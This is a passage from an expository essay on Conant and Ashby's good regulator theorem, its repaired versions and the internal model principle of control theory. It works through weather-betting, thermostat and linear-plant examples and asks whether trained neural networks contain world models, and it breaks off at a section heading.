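The isomorphism allows M to take many forms. M could be a tally of the reports of rain, from 0 to 3, and the number 0.985 need not appear anywhere. If each station were right 90% of the time, the same tally would work, but the probability of rain after two reports of rain would be 0.9 instead of 0.8. A ticket priced at 0.85 would then be worth buying, which it was not before. The two regulators have the same memory and differ only in the rule that turns the tally and the price into a decision.

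Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", though he allows that the encoding can vary. One reader replied that it is more accurate to attribute the posterior to the whole regulator, including its decision rule. The example supports this view, since the tally alone doesn't show how reliable the stations are.

### Do trained networks meet the conditions?

One reader of Wentworth's post took it to show that neural networks trained on very complex, open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models of their environments. Wentworth broadly agreed about how the theorem would apply, but said its variables would need careful matching to each type of network. The theorem's conditions are also demanding, and real networks fail some of them.

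Trained networks are not optimal, and the weather example shows that a small departure from optimality can remove part of the model. Suppose a regulator uses the same memory value for two and three reports of rain. The combined probability of rain is 0.896, so the regulator refuses a ticket priced at 0.90. After three reports it should have bought the ticket, for an expected gain of about 0.085. Three reports of rain occur 26% of the time, so the average loss is 0.022 each time that price comes up. If that loss is tolerable, the regulator doesn't need the fourth memory value.

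Nayebi replaces optimality with low average regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible chance of success, as a fraction of that best chance. Suppose one history of observations makes an event 80% likely, another makes it 20% likely, and an agent's memory is the same after both. It has to bet on whether the event will happen. However it bets, even at random, its regret averages at least 0.375 over the two histories. In general, if every probability involved is at least γ away from one half, the average regret is at least

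(share of cases in which memory merges histories that need opposite bets) × 2γ / (1 + 2γ).

An agent with low enough regret therefore can't merge many such histories. This result improves on the two-stage theorem because it applies to agents that make mistakes or act partly at random. But it covers only the distinctions that the bets test. Nayebi proves that even perfect play on even-odds bets doesn't generally reveal the underlying probabilities, just as the single ticket at 0.50 doesn't distinguish 0.8 from 0.985.

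Bets at many odds do reveal the probabilities. If the agent bets at K evenly spaced odds with an average regret of δ, an observer can estimate each event's probability from the share of the odds at which the agent backs it. The mean squared error is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten different odds and a regret of 0.01, this bound is 0.0225, which means a root-mean-square error of at most 0.15. Nayebi also shows that if two agents have vanishing regret on the same bets, and neither stores more distinctions than the confident bets require, their memories are the same up to relabelling.

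Trained networks don't generally store the minimum either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in transformers, the type of network behind most language models, different prompts produce different internal states at the last token, with probability one over the random starting weights, and that training preserves this property. In billions of comparisons on six language models, no two prompts had the same state. The paper also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from the internal states. In the weather example, such a network would give all eight strings different states, while a minimal memory has only four states.

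Half of Wentworth's theorem still holds, because the proof that different posteriors need different memories doesn't use condition 3. Any memory that allows optimal play on varied tasks must therefore still determine the posterior. But a tape recording of the three reports also determines the posterior, so without a limit on memory, the theorem no longer distinguishes a model from a record of the evidence.

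Whether a network computes the posterior is then an empirical question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open language models long strings of letters generated by 40 small random processes with hidden states. A linear formula could recover the posterior over the hidden states from the models' internal activity, with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. For most combinations of model and process, however, the internal activity contained enough information to make better predictions than the model did. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a method that looks only at the last three to five letters.

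Other networks depart from the theorem in different directions. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) reports a much rougher posterior in a trained model, with an R² of 0.49 at the best layer. In *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026), small transformers predicted the next step as well as possible, but at one stage of processing they held more information than this requires, enough to predict the whole future. All of these networks predicted sequences and controlled nothing, so they are only indirect evidence about regulators.

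Condition 4 is also harder to meet than it looks, because even an infinite set of tasks may not be varied enough. Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, consider an agent with two possible actions, each of which makes an object land somewhere on a plane. The goal g can be any point on the plane, and the cost is the squared distance between g and the landing point Y. The expected cost of an action is

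E|Y|² − 2g · E[Y] + |g|².

The last term is the same for both actions, so the comparison depends only on the difference in E|Y|² and the difference in the average landing point, which has two coordinates. These three numbers determine the better action for every goal on the plane, however complicated the hidden state is, so an agent with a minimal memory would merge any two posteriors that give the same three numbers.

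The reader who applied Wentworth's theorem to neural networks allowed for this problem by weakening the conclusion to say that training leads a network to store whatever information has mattered to its performance so far. This seems more plausible than the claim that the network stores the full posterior, but it means the network's model is only as detailed as the training tasks require.

Even a regulator that met all four conditions might not have a world model. A posterior over states doesn't include the effects of actions. Knowing that the probability of rain is 0.8 doesn't reveal whether an umbrella will keep anyone dry. In the two-stage theorem, the effects of actions help determine which strategy is optimal, but the regulator needs only a rule that turns M and Y into a response. Such a rule needn't predict what would happen if the regulator did something else. Nayebi's bets come closer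 to requiring such predictions, because each is a bet on what the agent will observe after a given sequence of actions.

### The thermostat objection

A commenter under Harwood's post asked for a practical example of the original setup, saying one was hard to find because the setup doesn't include time, the regulator can't see the outcome, and the outcome doesn't affect the system. A room thermostat, by contrast, holds the temperature at whatever value the user has set, "without modelling or learning anything". The commenter concluded that the theorem doesn't apply to thermostats or to anything else in control theory.

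Harwood replied that it was a toy model and that probably no practical example would meet all of these objections. Some had partial answers. The same problem could repeat at every time step, with no memory of earlier outcomes. A regulator that knows the dynamics can predict the outcome without seeing it, and the version with partial evidence allows for influences that the regulator can't observe. Harwood was interested in the theory of agents, and conceded that the theorem was "pretty useless for most practical applications of control theory".

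The commenter also raised the familiar problem that an outcome can have low entropy and still be bad. Harwood argued that reducing entropy is still often necessary for reaching a goal. The commenter answered that a thermostat with a target of 25 °C would be bad if it held the room tightly around 40 °C.

Wentworth's use of expected utility deals with the problem of the target, since a room at 40 °C can have a low utility, but it doesn't deal with the problem of time. In both Wentworth's and Harwood's theorems the regulator acts once, while a thermostat keeps responding to a temperature that its earlier actions have changed. Repeating a memoryless problem leaves out the effect of earlier actions, and the memory in the two-stage theorem holds only evidence that arrived before the regulator acted. For systems that run continuously, Harwood referred the commenter to the internal model principle.

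## The internal model principle for linear systems

The internal model principle applies to regulators that run continuously, as a thermostat does. It is more specific about what the controller must contain than the good regulator theorem and its repaired versions are. A plant described by a single equation illustrates most of the principle.

### One plant and three disturbances

Take the plant

x' = −x + u + d,

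where x' is the rate of change of x, u is the control action and d is the disturbance. The wanted value of x is 0, so x is also the error. With u = 0, a constant disturbance of d = 1 pushes x to 1 and holds it there.

Proportional control, u = −9x, turns the equation into x' = −10x + 1, and x settles at 0.1. A gain of 99 would reduce the error to 0.01, but no gain brings it to 0. Error feedback alone therefore needs a high gain to make the final error small. Engineers understood this by the 1930s, thanks to research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, according to Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018).

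To add integral action, let z be the running total of the error, so that z' = x, and set

u = −9x − 25z.

As with the heater, the total settles only when the error is zero. At that point 25z = d, for any constant d.

Let the disturbance be a ramp, d = t, which grows by 1 per unit of time. To cancel it, 25z must grow at the same rate, and z grows only while x is above 0. The error therefore settles at 1/25 = 0.04, or one over the integral gain. A second integrator removes this error. Let v be the running total of z, so v' = z, and set u = −9x − 25z − 20v. Then x can stay at 0 and z can stay constant while v grows at the required rate.

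Neither controller can cancel a sine wave, d = sin t. That takes an oscillator of the same frequency:

q' = r, r' = −q + x, u = −9x − 10r.

When x = 0, q and r oscillate forever. The early errors adjust the size and timing of this oscillation until 10r = sin t, which cancels the disturbance.

The table gives the error that remains in the long run. For the sine wave, it gives the height of the remaining oscillation.

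| Controller | d = 1 | d = t | d = sin t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional only | 0.1 | Grows without limit | 0.10 |
| With one integrator | 0 | 0.04 | 0.038 |
| With two integrators | 0 | 0 | 0.038 |
| With an oscillator | 0.1 | Grows without limit | 0 |

The oscillator is no better than plain proportional control against a constant disturbance. A controller that must reject both a constant and a sine wave needs an integrator and an oscillator.

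### Why the plant's numbers drop out

A little algebra explains the zeros in the table. Write s for "take the rate of change", so that sx means x' and s²x means the rate of change of x'. A constant satisfies sd = 0, a ramp satisfies s²d = 0, and sin t satisfies (s² + 1)d = 0. Let the plant have any loss rate a and any actuator gain g:

(s + a)x = gu + d.

A linear controller whose only input is the error has the form Mu = −Nx, where M and N are polynomials in s. With one integrator, for example, M = s and N = 9s + 25. Applying M to both sides of the plant's equation and substituting for Mu gives

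[(s + a)M + gN]x = Md.

If Md = 0, nothing drives x, and it decays to zero as long as the loop is stable. Otherwise, the right-hand side keeps driving x and an error remains. The integrator has M = s, which removes constants, and the oscillator has M = s² + 1, which removes sin t. Control theorists call the roots of M blocking zeros because they block certain signals from reaching the error.

The plant parameters a and g appear only on the left. They affect whether and how quickly the loop settles, but not the final error. This is why integral control is robust. With u = −9x − 25z and a = 1, the error goes to exactly zero for any positive actuator gain.

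When the error is zero, the controller's equation is Mu = 0, which has the same form as the condition Md = 0. The controller can therefore cancel exactly those disturbances that it could generate itself with no input, which is the internal model principle for this plant.

Stability is a separate requirement, and adding integrators makes it harder to meet. In the controller with two integrators, raising the second gain from 20 to above 250 makes x oscillate with growing amplitude.

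### Cancelling a measured disturbance

If a sensor measures d, a feedforward controller can cancel it by setting u = −d. On the original plant this gives x' = −x, so the error vanishes for every kind of disturbance, without an integrator or an oscillator. But this works only if the actuator gain is exactly 1. If the actuator delivers 90% of the commanded input, then x' = −x + 0.1d, and with d = 1 the error settles at 0.1. If it delivers 110%, the error settles at −0.1. A 10% mismatch in the gain leaves an error as large as the one under proportional feedback, which measured only x. With the same mismatch, a ramp disturbance makes the feedforward error grow without limit.

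The correct rule, u = −d/g, depends on a fact about the plant, as the heater's outdoor-thermometer rule does. The integral controller does not use g. With the weaker actuator, its stored total settles at a higher value.

### The theorem

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, proved the result for linear plants with any number of inputs and outputs. In the notation of *Output regulation and internal model principle*, a lecture chapter from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, the plant, the exosystem and the error are

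x' = Ax + Bu + Pw

w' = Sw

e = Cx − Qw.

Here x, u, w and e are lists of numbers, and the capital letters are matrices of fixed coefficients. The exosystem's state w covers the disturbances and any moving target for the output. The matrix S determines which kinds of signal the exosystem can produce. For a sine wave, S fixes the frequency and the starting state sets the height and timing, so one S covers every sine wave of that frequency.

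The theorem has four assumptions:

1. The plant is linear, and its coefficients don't change over time.
2. All disturbances and targets come from w' = Sw, and none of them dies out by itself.
3. The closed loop is stable, so with w = 0 the plant and the controller both return to rest.
4. The error goes to zero from every starting state, and this remains true after small changes to the plant's coefficients.

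Under these assumptions, the controller must use feedback of the regulated output and contain, inside the feedback loop, a copy of the exosystem's dynamics for each regulated output. Francis and Wonham (1975) call for "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals" (quoted in Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2021, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*).

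The converse also holds. Paunonen and Pohjolainen (2014), in *The Internal Model Principle for Systems with Unbounded Control and Observation*, state that a stabilising feedback controller regulates robustly if and only if it contains a suitable internal model. They point out that the engineer can therefore design the controller in two steps, first building in the model and then stabilising the loop.

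Edward Davison, also at the University of Toronto, reached much the same result by a different route. *The robust control of a servomechanism problem for linear time-invariant multivariable systems* (Davison, 1976) showed that any robust controller must consist of two devices. One is a servocompensator, which takes the error as its input and contains one subsystem per regulated output, all with identical dynamics set by the disturbances and targets. Davison described it as a generalisation of the classical integral controller. The other device only has to stabilise the loop. The controller tolerates even large changes to the plant, provided that the loop remains stable.

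Davison also found when such a controller exists. The plant needs at least as many independent inputs as regulated outputs, and the controller must be able to measure those outputs. If both conditions hold, a robust controller exists for "almost all" plants. If either fails, none exists. Because the controller relies on measurements of the outputs, it cannot correct for errors in them. If a thermometer reads one degree too high, integral action will hold the reading at exactly 20 °C and the room at 19 °C.

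Others were working on the problem at the same time. *Robust Solution of the Linear Servomechanism Problem*, a 1974 technical report from Rice University, extended an earlier solution from constant signals to arbitrary ones.

### Why the copy has to be there

Suppose the controller has reduced the error to exactly zero. The disturbance is still acting on the plant, so the controller must still be producing the action that cancels it. But the controller's only input is the error, which is now zero. The controller must therefore contain a part that generates the cancelling action without any input. If the disturbance is a sine wave, that part must generate a sine wave.

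The general proof writes this out in matrices. In the long run, the plant's state and the control action both depend on the exosystem's state alone, so x = Πw and u = Γw for some matrices Π and Γ. Substituting these into the plant's equations, with the error at zero, gives the regulator equations:

ΠS = AΠ + BΓ + P

CΠ = Q.

*Minimal order controllers for nonlinear output regulation* (2019) traces these equations to Francis and Wonham's 1975 paper and a 1977 paper by Francis. The equations determine what action the plant needs. In the worked example, with d = w, they give Π = 0 and Γ = −1/g, which is the ideal feedforward rule.

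Now let the controller be z' = Fz + Ge, u = Hz. With e = 0, its state follows z' = Fz. In the long run z also depends on w alone, so z = Σw for some matrix Σ, and

ΣS = FΣ

HΣ = Γ.

The first of these equations means that the controller's state evolves under F in step with the exosystem's state under S. The second means that the controller can determine the required action from its own state. Bin and colleagues therefore describe the controller as containing an internal model of the feedforward input needed to hold the error at zero.

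So far the argument has used only exact regulation by error feedback, which leaves a gap because Γ can be zero. Consider the plant x' = u, which has no losses, with a constant target of 20. Proportional control, u = −9(x − 20), takes x to exactly 20 without an integrator in the controller. The plant itself acts as the integrator, and holding x at the target takes no action. Requiring robustness to changes in the plant closes the gap. If the plant has a slight leak, x' = −0.1x + u, the same controller settles at 19.78. Holding x at 20 now takes a constant action of 2, which the controller can supply at zero error only if it has its own integrator.

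This example has a target but no disturbance. Laakkonen (2017), in *Robust Regulation of MIMO systems*, uses only target signals to prove that the internal model is necessary, and so concludes that robust tracking requires the model even without disturbances to the plant.

### One copy for each output

Robustness is also the reason for the repeated copies. Two rooms that each obey the worked plant's equation and face the same constant disturbance, d = 1, need the same correction, so a single integrator fed by the first room's error could serve both heaters. Both errors reach zero while the rooms are identical. If the second heater delivers only 90% of its nominal power, the first room still reaches zero error, but the second is left with an error of 0.011. Feeding the integrator the sum of the two errors doesn't help, because the sum goes to zero while the individual errors settle at −0.0055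 and 0.0055.

The two rooms now need corrections in a different ratio, and one stored number can't produce every possible ratio. With an integrator for each room, both errors go to zero for any heater gains that keep the system stable.

The eigenvalues of S identify the kinds of signal the exosystem produces, such as 0 for a constant and ±i for sin t. In *On the Structure of Robust Controllers for Infinite-Dimensional Systems*, Hämäläinen and Pohjolainen prove the general rule that, if there are p regulated outputs, each eigenvalue of S must occur at least p times among the eigenvalues of the controller's own dynamics. Control theorists call this a p-copy internal model.

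The number of copies depends on the number of outputs, not the number of disturbances. The controller has to reproduce each kind of signal, but it needn't represent each source separately. If the outdoor temperature, the heat from the neighbours' flat and the heat from a refrigerator are all constant, one integrator per room can cancel their combined effect. *Data-Driven Output Regulation via Internal Model Principle* (2024) accordingly uses a "minimum" p-copy internal model.

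A periodic disturbance with sharp corners, such as a sawtooth, is a sum of infinitely many sine waves, so under this rule the controller needs infinitely many oscillators to cancel it exactly. Paunonen and Pohjolainen mention disk drives, robot arms and power electronics as applications that need accurate tracking of such signals. They add that the loop usually can't be made to settle exponentially fast with an exosystem of this kind.

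### A copy of the disturbance generator

The copy reproduces the exosystem and need not resemble the plant. One of Paunonen and Pohjolainen's examples is the one-dimensional heat equation, which describes how heat spreads along a rod. The plant's state is the temperature at every point of the rod, so it is infinite-dimensional, but for constant disturbances and targets the internal model in their controller has only two dimensions.

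The same controller can also serve two plants that behave very differently. Take u = −9x − 25z and apply it to

Plant 1: x' = −x + u + d, with d = 1

Plant 2: x' = 5x + 2u + d, with d = 2.

Both loops are stable and settle at x = 0, z = 0.04 and u = −1, so the controller's contents are then identical in the two cases. If the control is now switched off, after one unit of time x rises to 0.63 in plant 1 and to 59 in plant 2, which is unstable without control. No calculation from the controller's contents could therefore give the right forecast for both plants.

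A world model would have to supply such forecasts. The internal model supports a narrower prediction. When the error is zero, the oscillator's future motion shows what action will be needed, provided that the disturbance keeps its present pattern. But the internal model does not include even the size of the disturbance. In the example, z = 0.04 corresponds to a disturbance of 1 in the first plant and 2 in the second.

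The choice of gains does depend on some information about the plant. If the actuator of plant 1 worked backwards, so that a positive u lowered x, the same controller would drive x away from 0 at an increasing rate. Whoever chose the gains had to know the sign of the actuator's effect and have some idea of its strength. This is far less information than a transition model contains, and the same fixed gains work for many plants.

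An engineer may also include a model of the plant. The KTH chapter, for example, constructs an error-feedback controller around an observer, which simulates the plant and the exosystem together and continually corrects the simulation using the measured error. One could use this plant model to forecast the effects of other actions. But the theorem doesn't require a plant model, and Davison describes the servocompensator as "quite distinct from an observer".

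### When exactness or robustness is not required

The controller needs an internal model only if the error must be exactly zero. If an error of 0.1 is acceptable in the worked example, proportional control is enough and the controller needs no memory. The theorem does not apply to an on/off thermostat, because some error is acceptable there too.

If the controller's copy of the disturbance generator is inexact, some error remains. For example, when the sine wave's frequency is 1.1 and the oscillator's is 1, the remaining error has an amplitude of 0.019. That is about a fifth of what proportional control with a gain of 9 leaves, so a rough model still helps. But raising the proportional gain to 51 also reduces the error to 0.019, without an oscillator. A small error is therefore not evidence that a controller contains even an approximate copy of the disturbance generator.

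Exact regulation tolerates errors in the model of the plant but not in the model of the exosystem. *Approximate robust output regulation of boundary control systems* (2017) notes that the controller's own dynamics can be changed only in rather specific ways, because they must include an exact internal model. Bin and colleagues also say that the regulators of Francis, Wonham and Davison cannot handle uncertainty in the exosystem. Later researchers developed adaptive controllers for that case. An integrator avoids this problem because it models a constant, which has no frequency to get wrong. This may partly explain why integral control is so common.

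If robustness is not required, a controller may need neither feedback nor an internal model, because feedforward can achieve zero error on a plant whose coefficients are exactly right. Wonham therefore separates two claims. If a controller uses error feedback and regulates perfectly, it contains an internal model. If it regulates perfectly and robustly, it must have both feedback and an internal model. Wonham argues for both claims in a setting of plain sets and functions, which is much more general than linear systems. The first claim needs a further condition even in the linear case, since proportional feedback with no memory perfectly regulated the lossless plant with a constant target. Wonham's condition is that the exosystem's state must be detectable from the controller's state while the error is zero.

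Paunonen and Pohjolainen observe that some changes to a plant's coefficients may be unrealistic, so a controller need not guard against all of them. *Reduced Order Internal Models in the Frequency Domain* (2016) shows that fewer copies may be enough when the engineer restricts the possible changes. For example, if a plant has three or more outputs but could only be in one of two known conditions, the controller doesn't need a full copy for every output. For the two rooms, one integrator is enough if their heaters can only weaken together.

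The theorem does not require an internal model of disturbances that die out by themselves. The KTH chapter notes that the problem then reduces to stabilising the plant.

### Conant and Ashby's case against error feedback

Conant and Ashby wrote that error feedback is demonstrably inferior because it cannot reduce the entropy of the outcomes to zero and "its success can only be partial". Integral control seems to refute this, since it can reduce steady-state error to exactly zero. Whether it does refute it depends on what counts as the outcome and how predictable the disturbance is.

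The claim came from Conant's earlier work. An index to Ashby's journal, on ashby.info's *Error* page, has a 1968 entry for "Conant's theorem", the theorem that an error-controlled regulator conserves information. The intuition behind it is sound, because if the outcome never varied, a regulator that observed only the outcome would receive no information about the disturbance and could not oppose it.

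The worked plant shows where that information goes. Suppose that everything is at rest under u = −9x − 25z when d jumps from 0 to 1. The error is then

x = t × e^(−5t),

which rises to 0.074 at t = 0.2 and fades away. The total area under this curve is 0.04, which is the final value of z. For a jump of any other size, the area changes in proportion. The error therefore did carry the size of the disturbance to the controller, as Conant's theorem implies, but it had to do so only once. The integrator then kept the result.

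If the outcome is the whole history of x, Conant and Ashby are right. Different disturbances produce different histories, and no error feedback can prevent the first deviation. They said the error-controlled centre in the cow's brain can't act until the blood temperature falls. But if the outcome is the value of x after the loop has settled, it is 0 for every constant disturbance, so its entropy is 0 bits. The need for an initial error doesn't imply that some error must persist.

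When disturbances keep changing, how well the loop regulates depends on how often a new change arrives. After a jump of size 1, the error stays above 0.001 for about 1.5 units of time. If such jumps come every 100 units, the error is below 0.001 more than 98% of the time. If they come several times per unit, the loop never settles. No exosystem generates noise that is new at every instant, and no internal model can cancel it, so Conant and Ashby's pessimism is justified in that case.

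In *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, Conant (1969) had already supplied the qualification missing from the 1970 paper. He described error-controlled regulators as coding devices that work by "taking advantage of constraints in the input sequence". A constant or sine-wave disturbance is about as constrained as a sequence can be.

Ashby's picture of regulation may explain the omission. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described the basic process as a single pass, in which a disturbance threatens, the regulator responds, and the two together produce the outcome. The regulator finishes its work before the rest of the system starts to move. Ashby's example is a mouse that reacts to the threat of a cat and reaches its hole before the claws strike. Error feedback is useless to the mouse because it will not get a second attempt, whereas a room's temperature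 can be corrected as many times as needed.

Conant and Ashby's other claim, that regulation by cause can in principle be perfect, is true only if the regulator's settings match the plant exactly. A 10% error in the actuator gain left a permanent error of 0.1. Francis and Wonham's theorem shows that when the plant's coefficients are even slightly uncertain, only a controller with error feedback can bring the error from a persistent, predictable disturbance to zero and keep it there. For such disturbances, this reverses Conant and Ashby's ranking of regulation by cause above regulation by error.

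Regulation by cause is still faster, and a controller can combine it with error feedback. When the actuator delivers 90% of its nominal effect and the disturbance jumps by 1, the error peaks at 0.08 under integral control alone. Adding the imperfect feedforward rule u = −d reduces that peak to 0.008, and the integrator then removes the remaining error. Feedback thus corrects the feedforward rule's mistakes in the worked plant, whereas Conant and Ashby regarded the cow's error feedback as only a reserve.

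## The principle beyond linear systems, and the assumptions it needs

The central step of the linear proof is that a controller driven only by the error has to act by itself once the error is zero. This step doesn't use linearity. *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle* (Wonham, 1976) extended the idea to abstract automata, machines that move from one state to the next by a fixed rule. In 2018 Wonham restated the theorem using plain sets and functions. This version covers both linear and nonlinear systems, but its assumptions are strong, and later writers have doubted that most real controllers meet them.

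### Wonham's theorem

The whole system consists of an exosystem, a controller and a plant, and time moves in steps. A fixed function takes the present state of all three parts to the next one. The exosystem drives the other two parts, and nothing acts back on it. Some states of the whole system form the target set, which usually contains exactly the states with zero tracking error. The theorem has four assumptions:

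- Internal stability: from any starting state, the system reaches a set of settled states, in which the exosystem's state determines the states of the controller and the plant.
- Perfect regulation: all the settled states are in the target set.
- Error feedback: while the system is in the target set, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
- Detectability: once the system has settled, anyone who watched the controller's states for long enough could work out the exosystem's state.

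Under the condition called "error feedback", the controller ignores the outside world. The name is odd, and Harwood admits in *The Internal Model Principle* to having first read it as the opposite of feedback. The name comes from the controller's input, which is the error signal, and the controller ignores the outside world because that signal is zero throughout the target set.

Write w for the exosystem's state and S(w) for its next state. Write Σ(w) for the controller's settled state when the exosystem is in w, and F for the rule by which the controller steps when it has no input. The theorem's main equation is

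F(Σ(w)) = Σ(S(w)).

Advancing the controller one step by itself gives the same result as advancing the exosystem one step and then reading off the controller's state. This is the equation ΣS = FΣ from the linear proof, with functions in place of matrices. The equation follows almost directly from the assumptions, because error feedback guarantees that the rule F exists and the other assumptions keep the system where F applies.

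Wonham also proves that the copy is faithful, meaning that different exosystem states correspond to different controller states. If w and w′ corresponded to the same controller state, then with no input the controller would pass through the same states from then on in both cases. Observing the controller could not distinguish w from w′, which would contradict detectability.

### Three squares

In *Distilling the Internal Model Principle part II*, Faustino illustrates the theorem with a target that moves around a ring of squares. With three squares, numbered 0, 1 and 2, the target moves one square forward at every step and returns from 2 to 0. A pursuer has to stay on the target's square, and its only input is whether the two are on the same square. If they are, the pursuer also moves one square forward, and otherwise it waits.

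| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pursuer | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Error | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

From any start, the pursuer reaches the target's square within two steps. After that it receives no error signal but must still match the target at every step, so it has to run through the cycle 0, 1, 2 by itself. If someone cut its sensor at step 3, it would stay with the target indefinitely.

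The addition game used to illustrate Conant and Ashby's theorem also had three events and three responses. In that game the regulator saw each event before responding, and a table with three entries was enough. The pursuer has to move at the same time as the target, so it also needs the order in which the squares come up.

The theorem restricts the pursuer only while it is on target. A pursuer that stepped backwards whenever it was off target would also catch up within two steps and would contain the same internal model. In *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood objects that an agent that steers the world from bad states to good ones should also need a model of the bad ones.

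Detectability matters if the exosystem has features that make no difference to the controller. Suppose the target is red on one lap and blue on the next. It now has six states, but the pursuer still has three, and its movements don't reveal the target's colour. Wonham solves this by replacing the exosystem with its "observable factor", which here is the target's position without its colour.

This remedy can leave very little to model. In the multiplication game, a switch stuck at 0 regulates perfectly, whatever the exosystem does. The switch's state never changes, so the observable factor has a single state, which the switch copies faithfully. Harwood points out that any controller matches any environment in this way if one lumps all the states of each together. Faustino finds non-trivial examples very hard to construct and asks readers to send them in.

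### Deriving feedback from robustness

The theorem so far assumes error feedback. For robust regulation, Wonham derives that condition instead of assuming it.

The argument fixes an exosystem state and a controller state, and varies the parameters of the exosystem and the plant. Wonham assumes that these variations are rich enough to move the exosystem and the plant through all their possible states. The controller's next state has to stay the same throughout, so it can depend only on the controller's present state. This is the error feedback condition, and the internal model follows as before.

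The argument requires that the plant's settled state can vary while the controller's stays the same. Many ordinary changes don't meet this condition. In the linear example, weakening the actuator also raised the total stored in the integrator. Wonham calls the assumption of rich variation crucial and says the principle represents only a primitive kind of intelligence, leaving learning and adaptation as open questions.

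### A model as a map onto a simpler system

Baltieri and colleagues examine what each assumption in this line of work contributes. They start from Hepburn and Wonham's proof of the internal model principle for smooth nonlinear systems and rework it for systems with discrete states and time steps.

Their definition of a model is a map that preserves the dynamics. For systems without inputs, M models X if there is a map μ from the states of X onto the states of M such that

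μ(next state of x) = next state of μ(x).

"Onto" means that every state of M corresponds to at least one state of X. Several states of X may share a state of M, so a model can be simpler than the thing it models. For example, a 12-hour dial models a 24-hour clock that advances in whole hours. The dial shows 3 at both 3:00 and 15:00, and an hour later it shows 4 in both cases. A dial with five positions would not be a model, because at 23:00 it would show 3, the remainder when 23 is divided by 5, and would move next to 4, but midnight corresponds to 0.

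Systems with inputs need a second map, which matches the inputs of X to those of M. This map must also be onto, so if X has no inputs, M can't have any that matter.

Baltieri and colleagues call the exosystem the environment, and their four assumptions are close to Wonham's. The pursuer, which is both the controller and the plant, meets all four.

| Assumption | What it requires | In the three-square example |
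|---|---|---|
| 1 | The environment runs by itself and drives the plant; the plant and the controller affect each other | The target moves regardless of the pursuer |
| 2 | From any start, the system eventually enters the target states and stays there | The pursuer is on target within two steps |
| 3 | After that, the controller's next state depends only on its present state | The pursuer moves forward at every step |
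| 4 | After that, each environment state occurs with exactly one state of the whole system | If the target is on 1, so is the pursuer |

Under the first three assumptions, the controller models the whole closed loop (the environment, the plant and the controller itself). The proof uses the map μ, which takes the state of the whole system to the controller's state. Assumption 3 ensures that μ preserves the dynamics. Adding assumption 4 gives Hepburn and Wonham's conclusion that the controller models the environment, because each environment state then determines the state of the whole system and therefore the controller's state.

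The difference shows up if the pursuer has a lamp that is on at every other step and has no effect on the pursuit. The controller now has six states, three positions with the lamp on and three with it off, and it still models the closed loop. But assumption 4 fails, because the target can be on square 1 with the lamp either on or off. The target has only three states, which can't map onto six, so by this definition the pursuer no longer models the target, even though its position still copies the target's exactly.

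### Why real controllers break assumptions 3 and 4

Baltieri and colleagues describe assumption 4 as strong and "hard to motivate in practice", and they regard the theorem that does without it as the stronger result. The lamp suggests why the assumption is hard to motivate, since any memory or moving part whose state the environment doesn't determine breaks it, even if that part has nothing to do with regulation. A stable linear loop automatically satisfies the assumption in the long run, because the effect of its initial state dies out. That is why the linear proof could write x = Πw and z = Σw. An on/off thermostat doesn't satisfy it, because if the outside temperature stays at 5 °C, the environment has one state while the room and the heater keep cycling through many.

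Assumption 3 is reasonable for a controller that brings the error to exactly zero, but it fails when the target is a range and there is noise. Suppose a coin flip raises or lowers the water in a tank by 1 cm every minute, and the level has to stay within 5 cm of a mark. A controller that measures the level and undoes the last flip keeps the water within 1 cm of the mark. Without correction, the level leaves the permitted range after 36 minutes on average. A fixed programme of corrections would also fail eventually, because it couldn't match the flips. A successful controller must therefore keep responding to the level even while the level is acceptable, so it never becomes autonomous.

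Most practical regulators are probably closer to the tank than to the pursuer. Harwood notes that in many real systems the error becomes small but never reaches zero. He doubts that small errors can always be treated as zero, and a nearly autonomous controller as autonomous, because the neglected errors might grow in a chaotic system. If the environment itself is subject to randomness, no autonomous deterministic controller can stay synchronized with it.

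### Clocks, rocks and trivial models

The definition also allows what Baltieri and colleagues call a trivial model, where a system splits into two parts that don't affect each other and one part serves as the model of the whole. For example, if two clocks are each set to an arbitrary time, either clock is a model of the pair, but its reading gives no information about the other clock. The stuck switch is also a trivial model, since a part with only one state carries no information about the rest.

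Harwood uses two clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton, to show that the principle's notion of a model is purely correlational. If both clocks show the correct time, each reading reveals the other. The clocks satisfy the theorem's conditions, but smashing the Brighton clock would not change the one in Aberystwyth.

Thobani gives a more extreme example, a rock on a beach where the waves alternate between high and low. A high first wave throws the rock permanently up the beach, while a low one leaves it on the seabed. The rock is slightly radioactive, so its decay acts as a clock. Its location records whether the first wave was high or low, and its radioactivity records how many waves have come since. Together, these determine the present wave. If the rock's states are grouped by the wave they occur with, the rock meets the principle's criteria for an internal model of the sea, even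 though it controls nothing.

Thobani's other counterexample is a bicycle's suspension spring, whose length follows the height of the ground. Requiring that the exosystem have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect would exclude the spring but not the rock, because no wave touches the rock after the first. Thobani concludes that a genuine model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour.

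By that standard the pursuer does better than the rock. The pursuer would lose the target if someone scrambled the order of its three positions, whereas nothing depends on the rock's location or radioactivity. But this difference comes from the details of the example, since the theorem's conditions don't require the controller's state to affect the outcome.

For Baltieri and colleagues, the model need not correspond to any separate mechanism in the controller. Their μ is a relation between two systems, which a designer or an observer describes from outside. They also quote Wonham's description of the environment as a "convenient fiction" that lets the designer specify which disturbances the controller must handle.

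### A Bayesian filter that ignores its observations

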